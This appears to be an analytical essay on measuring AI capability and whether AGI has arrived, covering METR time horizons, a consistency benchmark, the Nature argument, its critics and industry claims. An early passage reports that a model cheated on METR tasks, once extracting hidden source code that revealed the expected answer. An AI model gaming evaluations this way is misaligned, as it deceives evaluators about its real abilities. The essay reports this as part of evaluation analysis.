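The estimates for the two Claude models come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but within two months thought that guess was much too low. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, which means it grew about 3.6-fold each year. Faisal says it now doubles every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth each year.

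This trend's direction is much clearer than any single recent figure. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved most of the tasks and few of the remaining ones were long. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and by May 2026 it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

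METR (2026) found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected cheating and treated the runs that involved it.

Even a precise horizon would need careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a machine. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the growth in horizons in earlier years may have come from models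 crossing this range.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), presents a new version of METR's test that responds to the shortage of hard tasks. The new version adds much longer tasks and some that need judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computers can't easily check this kind of work, which makes it harder to train models for and may be why coding has advanced faster.

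### Why long tasks fail

The gap between a 50% and an 80% horizon matters because few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Even a small error rate can ruin a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the steps are independent, and one mistake spoils the result. Its chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, over twenty steps and 8% over fifty. To complete a twenty-step task 80% of the time, it would need to get each step right 98.9% of the time.

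If a constant risk of failure were the whole explanation, the 80% horizon would always be about a third of the 50% horizon, since log(0.8)/log(0.5) is 0.32. GPT-5's 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. The 12-hour 50% horizon that Huxiu reports would imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, not 70 minutes. Agents fail more often on short tasks than this calculation predicts and succeed more often on long ones, so something other than length must make some tasks hard for them.

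METR's results for individual tasks suggest that an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate was thus mostly an average of tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't. In the extreme case, an agent that gets every step right on 95% of tasks and every step wrong on the other 5% would complete 95% of twenty-step tasks. If each step instead had an independent 95% chance of success, it would complete only 36%. The 36% figure also assumes that agents can't go back and correct a mistake, which they can.

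If an agent fails at random, an employer will catch many of the failures by running it several times and comparing the answers. If it always fails at the same tasks, the runs may agree on a wrong answer, and the employer needs a person who knows which tasks not to give it.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on questions that look easy and have only one step for the user. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Questions in a family need the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout.

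Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. Kelly and colleagues then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or sixteen correct answers in total. This measure is much stricter than a single-try score. A model that gets a question right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83%, but its chance of four correct answers is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six tries leave out the mistake.

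For comparison, the last column of the table gives the result each model would have had if all sixteen answers were independent and equally likely to be correct.

| Model | One try | All sixteen correct | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
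| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Small differences on a single try become large ones when a model has to be right every time. Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29 points behind when every try must be right. Every model still did far better on this stricter measure than it would have if its errors were independent, because its mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. This was clearest for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had an average 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times, so when it failed a question once, it nearly always failed it again. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it sometimes got right.

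Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, since they solved at least one question in almost every family. That seems too generous. A model needs only one correct answer out of sixteen to pass on this measure, so it can fail one of the four questions every time and still appear fully capable. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions in the family produced 11 wrong answers in total. Since the models came from three companies, the picture probably contained something they cannot see well, which is a likelier explanation than bad luck.

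Mistakes of visual perception, such as misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. More reasoning did little to prevent them, because it can help a model catch arithmetic errors but can't recover a detail the model never took in. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on visual ones.

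People also make mistakes on these questions. Four people tried one question from each family without tools, and 90.8% of their answers were correct, even after Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that fewer than three of the four could solve. The five best models each scored higher on a single try. The people did not repeat the questions or try the variants, so there is no human baseline for the stricter measure. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models rarely got it wrong. Models had difficulty counting objects, which people found easy.

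The percentages are lower than they would be for a random sample of ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several models had already failed. The comparison between one try and sixteen is still useful for any process that runs the same kind of request thousands of times. A company that used a model with a 97.8% success rate to read 10,000 delivery forms would expect about 220 errors, and if the errors all came from one unusual layout, every form from a particular supplier might be wrong.

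### From tasks to whole jobs

A score based on paid work only estimates how often a model will produce acceptable work on similar tasks, given the same kind of instructions and files. That is more useful to an employer than a score on an expert exam. Concluding that the model can do a whole job requires further assumptions, and METR gives several reasons why its own tasks don't justify them.

The people who set METR's time limits were new to each task, so an eight-hour horizon corresponds to a day's work by a recent hire or an outside contractor. Someone familiar with the project might need much less time. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and definite criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and aims that no program can score. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using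 automatic tests. A program can pass every test but still be too badly organised for a colleague to maintain.

A job that lasts for years may still consist of many short tasks. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Some jobs, such as answering routine enquiries, are similar, and a model with a short time horizon might do most of the work in them. In other jobs, a decision in March depends on what went wrong in January. The time horizon matters more in these jobs, but even a horizon of a week is little evidence of how a model would do on a project of several months.

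Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests exaggerate the length of task that models can handle. Naam compared estimates based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about research work inside the companies. At 80% success, the estimated task lengths for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are less reliable than they look because Naam converted ECI scores into hours rather than using METR measurements. The conversion assumes that points on the index correspond to hours in a regular way. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, as Naam discusses. Such errors could shrink the gap considerably, but they would have to be very large to account for all of it.

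How much an employer gains from a model depends partly on how long people take to check its work, which even an accurate success rate doesn't measure. Suppose a team has 30 reports to write, each of which takes a person four hours, and a model produces an acceptable report five times out of six. Writing them all by hand takes 120 hours. If a person can check a report in one hour, the team spends 30 hours checking and 20 hours rewriting the five bad ones, and saves 70 hours. If checking each report takes three and a half hours, because the reader has to go back to the original documents, the total is 125 hours, five more than without the model, even though the model's benchmark score is the same.

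## Whether present models already qualify

The most developed case that AGI has already arrived came seven months before GPT-6 Astra. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that current language models have general intelligence "by reasonable standards". The four authors work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science, and had debated the question among themselves for about a year.

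### The argument in *Nature*

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on a news site for philosophers, both describe the argument. It can be set out in four premises:

1. General intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in many domains such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. It does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like brain or body, or superhuman ability.
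2. People credit each other with general intelligence because of how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside anyone's head. The same kind of evidence should count for machines.
3. Current language models supply that evidence, and more of it than anyone demands of an individual person.
4. An artificial system with general intelligence is AGI.

If all four are true, current models are AGI. Chen and colleagues set no exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary. They rely instead on clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it however well they calculate.

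For the third premise, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which they consider demonstrated by the 2025 experiment in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary discoveries. They think models have reached the first two tiers and that requiring the third would disqualify nearly every human.

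### What the first premise leaves out

Critics say a system without a body can't be generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, thinks this reply misunderstands the objection. He says critics require a body because a generally intelligent system must get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, and that Hawking had a body and aims of his own.

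Conner's reason supports requiring interaction, but a model can interact without a body. A model playing ARC-AGI-3, for example, presses a key, sees what changes and revises its idea of the rules. Another commenter, Daniel Story, has a better objection. Chen and colleagues start by informally defining AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and guiding a hand through a cluttered cupboard takes a lot of cognition. They call it anthropocentric to require such skills, but their definition already uses humans as the standard. Whether a model without a body can do "almost all" of the tasks depends on how many of them are physical, and the word "most" in OpenAI's charter causes the same difficulty.

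Autonomy raises a similar problem. Chen and colleagues accept that models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually start work only when a user asks. They compare such a system to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when people consulted it. The otherwise sympathetic blog post *By reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent* calls the lack of autonomy the strongest remaining objection, because forming goals and acting on them seems central to intelligence.

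Part of the disagreement is about what a goal is. GPT-6 Astra had to work out what counted as winning each ARC-AGI-3 game, so it can find a goal that nobody has described to it, but it did not decide to play the games. Most employees also pursue aims that somebody else chose, though a good one notices without being asked when a supplier stops answering emails. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so the oracle comparison can't establish AGI in that sense even if it succeeds.

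One complaint is that models need far more examples than children do to learn. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. This reply works only if one already measures intelligence by performance and not, like Chollet, by efficiency of learning.

It also doesn't address lasting memory. Both chess masters remember yesterday's game, whereas GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories in the ten-domain test. David Duffy, also commenting on Daily Nous, offers a better defence by comparing models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that can leave them unable to form new memories. Few people would say that such a patient has lost all general intelligence, though hardly any employer could give them a job that requires remembering what happened last month. If the defence succeeds, a system can have general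 intelligence in Chen and colleagues' sense and still be unable to do much ordinary work.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, however, says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that whether memories are stored in the model's weights or as notes on a scratchpad is a detail, as long as the whole system learns from its user and adapts. Two years earlier, he says, people would have expected models to need very long context windows, but short ones with written notes have worked surprisingly well. Notes can record facts, such as a client's dislike of phone calls, but it is less clear that they can replace practice, since a person can write down everything about riding a bicycle and still be unable to ride one.

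Models also make things up. Chen and colleagues reply that this is becoming rarer, and that people also have false memories and perceptual illusions, which they often describe with confidence. That is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection, but several philosophers on Daily Nous argued that models' mistakes differ from people's and are harder to predict. One commenter noted that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where their knowledge runs out.

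In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to the *Nature* comment, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite an experiment of this kind. Models and people judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same verdict. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers even when told the evidence was uncertain. The study dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

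Models also have weak perception, and even the best still miscount objects in pictures that people find easy. Chen and colleagues respond to such gaps by arguing that nobody has every ability. Humans aren't unintelligent because they can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, and a blind person is no less generally intelligent for being unable to see. However, a model may misread a delivery form without detecting the error, whereas a blind person knows not to read one by eye.

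Each of these excuses is reasonable by itself, but together they exclude much of the breadth that the first premise requires. Physical skill, self-chosen goals, lasting memory and accurate vision are a large part of what people do with their minds. The more of them Chen and colleagues set aside, the more their case depends on language, mathematics and code.

### Whether behaviour is enough

The second premise has drawn the most criticism from philosophers. On Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough look-up table could answer any typed question without being intelligent. The usual reply is that such a table would be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin accepts this but thinks it is irrelevant, because the example only has to show that something unintelligent can produce the right output.

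The lookup-table thought experiment shows that behaviour and intelligence are different things. It does little to settle whether behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in practice, since nobody could build such a table. Private tests matter so much because a company can store answers to known questions but not to games it has never seen.

Maudlin's other argument is harder to answer. A shopper can tell at a glance that the apples in a grocery store grew on a tree. A shopper who knew that many people had spent years making imitation fruit would have to look more closely, and wouldn't be biased against the apples for doing so. Similarly, a person's good answer is evidence of intelligence partly because we know how people come to give good answers. Engineers trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing to produce similar writing, so a good answer from a model is not the same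 evidence of intelligence as a good answer from a person.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a related point with pigeons. Trained pigeons can sort photographs they have never seen into those with people and those without, but nobody concludes that they can reason abstractly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far when they add that behavioural similarity provides "no insight" into the processes underneath, because different behaviours rule out different explanations. A pigeon that sorted photographs, then wrote a computer program and learned an unfamiliar game would be much harder to explain by narrow training. Maudlin's argument is therefore a reason to ask for more varied evidence from a machine than from a person, but not to ignore that evidence however much there is.

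The third premise has more support now than it did in February. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed models' solutions to open mathematical problems as mostly fast recombination of existing techniques, and said models struggled with long tasks. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has scored 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, and agents have completed tasks that take people days. The evidence is weakest for practical reasoning, which belongs to the expert tier but has no test comparable to an olympiad.

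*Turing cycles* (2026), another blog post, objects to the fourth premise because Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same. AGI has acquired meanings that "general intelligence" doesn't have, so someone could accept that models have general intelligence, in the sense that a clever person with severe amnesia does, and still deny that they are AGI as OpenAI, ARC Prize or Google DeepMind defines it.

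### What Brockman and Huang said

The public claims of September 2026 came with much less argument. In the Stratechery interview, recorded before Astra's launch, Brockman called AGI a "blurry thing". He thought either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. TechRepublic reported that he went further at the launch on 3 September, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there". He also left it to readers to decide, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

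Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained Astra. Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips and had invested $30 billion in the company that February. Readers had little evidence for Huang's claim besides his word, though these business ties don't make it wrong. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and arguing that no lab could safely keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

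The AGI Society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web connects Brockman's remark with OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but that phrase isn't a test either. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans the phrase refers to, what the systems have to be smarter at, and what tools they can use.

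In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, found no mention of this test in Huang's September post. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could theoretically build such a company, but this would stay hypothetical until one person with a model, or an agent alone, had done it. Even then, a company's valuation depends on investors and competitors, so the test has the same weakness as the profit target once reported in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

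Most of the specialists whom reporters asked rejected the claim, though for different reasons. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if Astra could do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old could. Chen and colleagues could agree with him and still call Astra AGI, because they don't require it to match people at everything. Johnson thought nobody could establish the claim without a more stable definition. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to move his music playlists from one service to another. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

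### One model against each definition

The AGI Society responded to Brockman and Huang by assessing Astra against tests that researchers had already proposed. For two of these tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society had no results for Astra and relied on results from earlier GPT models. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it.

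The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

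The table applies the definitions and tests from the earlier sections, along with Huang's and the *Nature* argument, to Astra. "Not measured" means no published result settles the question.

| Definition or test | GPT-6 Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Not measured | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025 |
| First two tiers of the *Nature* argument | Met | Very strong in mathematics and science; thinner evidence on practical reasoning |
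| OpenAI's charter | Not measured | No GDPval result; 41.4% on business workflows in AutomationBench |
| "Generally smarter than humans" | Not measured | No agreed test |
| Nilsson's employment test | Not met for all jobs | Some jobs need a body; nobody has counted the fraction it can do |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Not measured | Would need Nobel-level results in most relevant fields |
| Competent AGI (Google DeepMind) | Not measured | The scale has no benchmark |
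| 100% on the ten-domain score | Not measured | The last published score is GPT-5's 57% |
| Human median on ten faculties | Not measured | Researchers are still building the tests |
| Universal intelligence | Not measured | Nobody can calculate it, and it has no pass mark |
| ARC Prize's definition | Not measured | The near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score covers only small games |
| Huang's billion-dollar company | Not measured | No such company in evidence |
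| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Not measured | No ruling from the judges |

Present models clearly meet only the standard that has no required score. They would probably fail several of the tests marked "not measured". For instance, the ten-domain test doesn't allow external tools in its memory tasks, and Brockman's description of notes in a scratchpad suggests that OpenAI's products depend on such tools. Models might pass some of the others. Astra scored an impressive 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, but neither result includes the comparison with workers that the charter's definition requires.

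### The Marcus and Brundage tasks

The last test in the table began as a bet between Gary Marcus, the sceptic, and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. On 30 December 2024 they agreed on ten tasks and declared that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

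A panel that both men accept will decide the bet. The ten tasks can't go to ten completely separate systems, but developers may tailor a system to a task at reasonable cost. The suggested amount is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The bet excludes physical tasks, partly so that the result won't depend on advances in hardware. The last column gives the closest published evidence about Astra from the results above, where there is any.

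| Task | Human standard | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and twists | Ordinary adult | |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond its literal text | Ordinary adult | |
| Write engaging obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adult | |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | |
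| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Best humans | |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Best humans | |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Best humans | Proposed Navier–Stokes proof, by a different model |
| Turn written proofs into a form a computer can check | Best humans | Formalised the proposed Navier–Stokes proof |

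Astra's case is strongest for the games and the proofs. But the ARC-AGI-3 games are small and turn-based, while the bet covers almost any video game. For the proofs, Marcus and Brundage later clarified that a system should convert all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, so one success isn't enough, however difficult the proof.

The test is harder to pass than it looks, because a system that managed all six of the ordinary and expert tasks would still need two of the remaining four. Formalising proofs could be one, but the system would also have to write a book or screenplay good enough for a major prize, or make a historic discovery. Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of the "well-educated adult" standard, but hardly any well-educated adults could pass it. Failing the test would therefore be only weak evidence against AGI as Chen and colleagues define it, though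 passing would be strong evidence for it.

### Who moved the goalposts?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse critics of changing the standard whenever a machine meets it. Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) gives the usual history. When computers mastered chess, critics said the game only needed brute-force calculation. When language models wrote poetry and passed law exams, critics called them "stochastic parrots" that repeat patterns from their training data. Chen and colleagues add that debates about AGI often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. They say industry leaders require AGI to be perfectly reliable or make revolutionary discoveries, which nobody expects of an individual human.

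Marcus had replied that Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus himself of shifting the debate to the ten tasks in his bet after he helped develop the ten-domain definition. It argues that several of those tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

Forrester is right about the difficulty of the tasks, but the dates don't support the idea of a shift. The 2024 bet drew on lists that Marcus published in 2023 and 2024, and the ten-domain definition appeared in October 2025. Marcus went back to an older standard that is harder in some respects but leaves out much of what the newer one tests. He can fairly be criticised for supporting both standards, since a model could meet one and not the other.

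Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite charge, that proponents have lowered the standard. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people with commercial incentives have since replaced that meaning with benchmark scores or a share of paid work. In their view, no system has met the original standard.

Some definitions of AGI have become easier to meet over time and others harder, so each side can cite a pair of them as evidence that its opponents changed the standard. Definitions became easier when they dropped physical work, but the ten-domain score requires more than most educated adults could manage. The idea that AGI means replacing people at work was already in Mark Gubrud's definition, so it is not a recent commercial invention. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's later definition is closer to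 what Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe as the original standard.

Replacing a test of intelligence can be fair when evidence shows that the test doesn't work. Deep Blue showed that a machine could win at chess without broad intelligence, which was a reason to give up chess as a test without having to change the definition of intelligence.

Critics are harder to defend if they say a test never mattered only after a machine has passed it. ARC Prize avoided this by giving its warning about ARC-AGI-3 at launch. Marcus and Brundage wrote down their tasks, deadline and pass mark three years ahead. Proponents can and should set their criteria in advance too, as Huang's disappearing billion-dollar company shows.

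### Whether a threshold is worth having

Some researchers think the question of whether AGI has arrived has no useful answer. *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that AGI doesn't mark a sudden change in AI systems or their effects on the world. If it were such a momentous event, they suggest, it should be obvious when somebody has built it. They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI is "not an actionable event" for businesses, developers or policymakers, whichever definition the company uses. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2025), AI's effects depend on how it spreads over a long period, not on a sudden breakthrough.

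Taken literally, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about businesses was false when they made it, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still had an AGI clause. But the companies removed the clause within a year without any change in what AGI meant, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's larger point.

Financial markets offer some evidence about whether investors expect a sudden change. Halperin argues that if investors expect AI to speed up economic growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have climbed by three or four points since 2021. He attributes part of this rise to spending on data centres, but Astra added little to it. He also cites work by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term American bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major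 model releases.

These figures are evidence that investors, at least, don't expect a declaration of AGI to mean immediate economic transformation. They can't settle whether Astra is AGI, because investors who thought it was, but expected companies to take decades to adopt it, would behave much like investors who thought it wasn't.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to a region whose borders blur as you approach them. In 1997, a machine that could pass a bar exam, write a sonnet and prove a new theorem would have seemed clearly to qualify as AGI. Today its status is less clear, because the same machine may be unable to remember what its user told it last week. Brockman similarly told Stratechery that OpenAI initially expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it hasn't happened that way.

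A vague boundary isn't enough reason to abandon a concept. Nobody can say exactly when a child becomes an adult, but a toddler clearly isn't one. Chen and colleagues make the same argument by contrasting people with calculators. Present models pose a different problem because their abilities are uneven. A person halfway to adulthood is roughly halfway in most respects, whereas a model can be far above human level in mathematics and far below it in memory. Defining the boundary more precisely wouldn't settle how to weigh those two abilities.

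Thresholds for specific abilities can be useful even if a general one isn't. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. According to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety testing and limited the strongest of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Calling Astra AGI neither specifies an ability nor has consequences like these, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

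### Judging the claims themselves

Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for judging claims that use the term, a middle position between choosing one definition and giving up on all of them. The procedure scores each definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. A separate audit then covers who wrote the definition, who benefits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it, and who may change the standard later.

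The procedure also makes hidden choices explicit. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks", for example, doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. Such details can matter a great deal. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers was 2047, while the date for full automation of labour was 2116. Recent progress makes both dates look late, but a 69-year gap between capabilities that sound almost the same shows how much the wording affected the answers.

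Huang and Brockman both work for companies that gain from their September claims. Huang, who runs a company that sells the chips, named no standard and certified the result himself. Brockman left certification to each reader. The bet has much stronger safeguards, because two people who disagree wrote the terms together and neither can choose the judges alone. It is weaker on revision, since the two have already amended two of the tasks and the judges have broad discretion. ARC Prize sets its own definition and runs the tests, but it publishes its methods and had no product to sell when it declined to call Astra AGI.

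Aguilera Briones accepts that a definition may be good even if it comes from an interested party. The audit shows how much independent checking a claim needs, but it can't determine whether learning matters more than performance, or memory more than mathematics.

Aguilera Briones also doubts that better evidence about models will end the dispute, because "intelligence" is a term of praise as well as a description, and people disagree about what deserves the praise. That seems right about the word, but people can answer narrower questions without agreeing on what intelligence is. For example, they can test whether a model can turn all 20 of 20 mathematical papers into proofs that a computer can check, or whether a company can let it process the month's invoices unsupervised.

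## What separates missing context from missing capability

Suppose a company lets a model process the month's invoices, and the model pays a supplier whose bills the finance director had decided to hold back. If the decision was in an email that nobody gave the model, a careful person with the same files would have made the same mistake. If the model had the email and paid anyway, more information wouldn't have helped. The company loses the same amount in both cases, but the two mistakes need different remedies.

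Missing context and missing capability are the two main explanations for strong models delivering less value at work than their test scores suggest. If the problem is missing context, a model would do acceptable work once it had the organisational context, meaning the facts, customs, history and decision rights particular to one organisation. If the problem is missing capability, it would still fall short with all of that information, the right tools and the authority to act.

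Bakal (2026), who works at Yahoo, gives a strong version of the context explanation in *Knowledge Activation*, writing that the obstacle for software agents in companies is "not model capability but knowledge architecture". Models learn programming mostly from public code, where the conventions are public too. Each company has its own naming rules, deployment procedures and compliance policies, and more training on public text won't teach models these. An agent therefore guesses, a senior engineer corrects it, and the agent then breaks another rule it hasn't been told about.

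### Technical and organisational difficulty

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of difficulty at work. Technical difficulty is the difficulty of doing a task when the worker already has the objective, the inputs and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty arises when the worker has to find those things, reconcile them or get them from other people.

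The main example is a human resources employee who has to set service dates for a group of staff after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the right date could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may conflict, and some of the information may be confidential. With a deadline approaching, the order in which the employee contacts people also matters.

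| | Organisationally simple | Organisationally difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Technically simple | Calculate current stock from the company's records | Set service dates after a merger |
| Technically difficult | Solve an engineering problem from a complete specification | Design a clinical trial for a new drug |

Barres and colleagues then checked how many of 522 prominent benchmarks include organisational difficulty. They drew the benchmarks from industry indices, recognised conference papers and AI companies' reports. Only 118 (23%) are described as including any of six organisational conditions, such as scattered information, divided authority or conflicting interests, and 81 (16%) report a separate result for at least one condition. Two benchmarks involve tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, and four require the agent to get information from colleagues. GDPval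 has none of the six conditions, because the model works alone with the files it needs.

Coverage has improved from 1 of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of the 129 published in 2026. Coverage is also better among less prominent tests. Of 523 conference papers on organisational or game-based benchmarks, 77% claimed at least one condition.

Two of the four authors work for Mercor, which sells evaluation data and would benefit if AI developers decided they needed new benchmarks. The other two are at Copenhagen Business School. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified each benchmark from its paper, so it would have missed any conditions the paper doesn't describe. When the researchers repeated the process for 40 benchmarks, 94% of the labels for claimed conditions agreed, which shows that the model was consistent but not that it was right. Still, errors would have to be very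 common to turn 23% into a majority.

The count means most benchmark scores are weak evidence about organisational work. It doesn't show that models are bad at such work, or that missing context causes their failures. An agent could get the service dates wrong because nobody gave it the merger agreement, or because it had the agreement and didn't notice that it contradicted the handbook. Barres and colleagues call the ability to cope with such conditions "organizational navigation capability" and attribute it to the agent, not its surroundings.

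### Four cases

| What goes wrong | Example from the merger | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is in writing, but the agent has no access to it | The merger agreement is on a drive the agent can't open | Context |
| The agent has the fact but doesn't find or use it | The agreement is among its files, but it relies on the handbook | Capability |
| The fact exists only in people's heads | An administrator remembers an exception for one office | Context, unless the agent could have asked or learned |
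| The agent has no authority to act | It knows the date, but only a manager may enter it | Neither |

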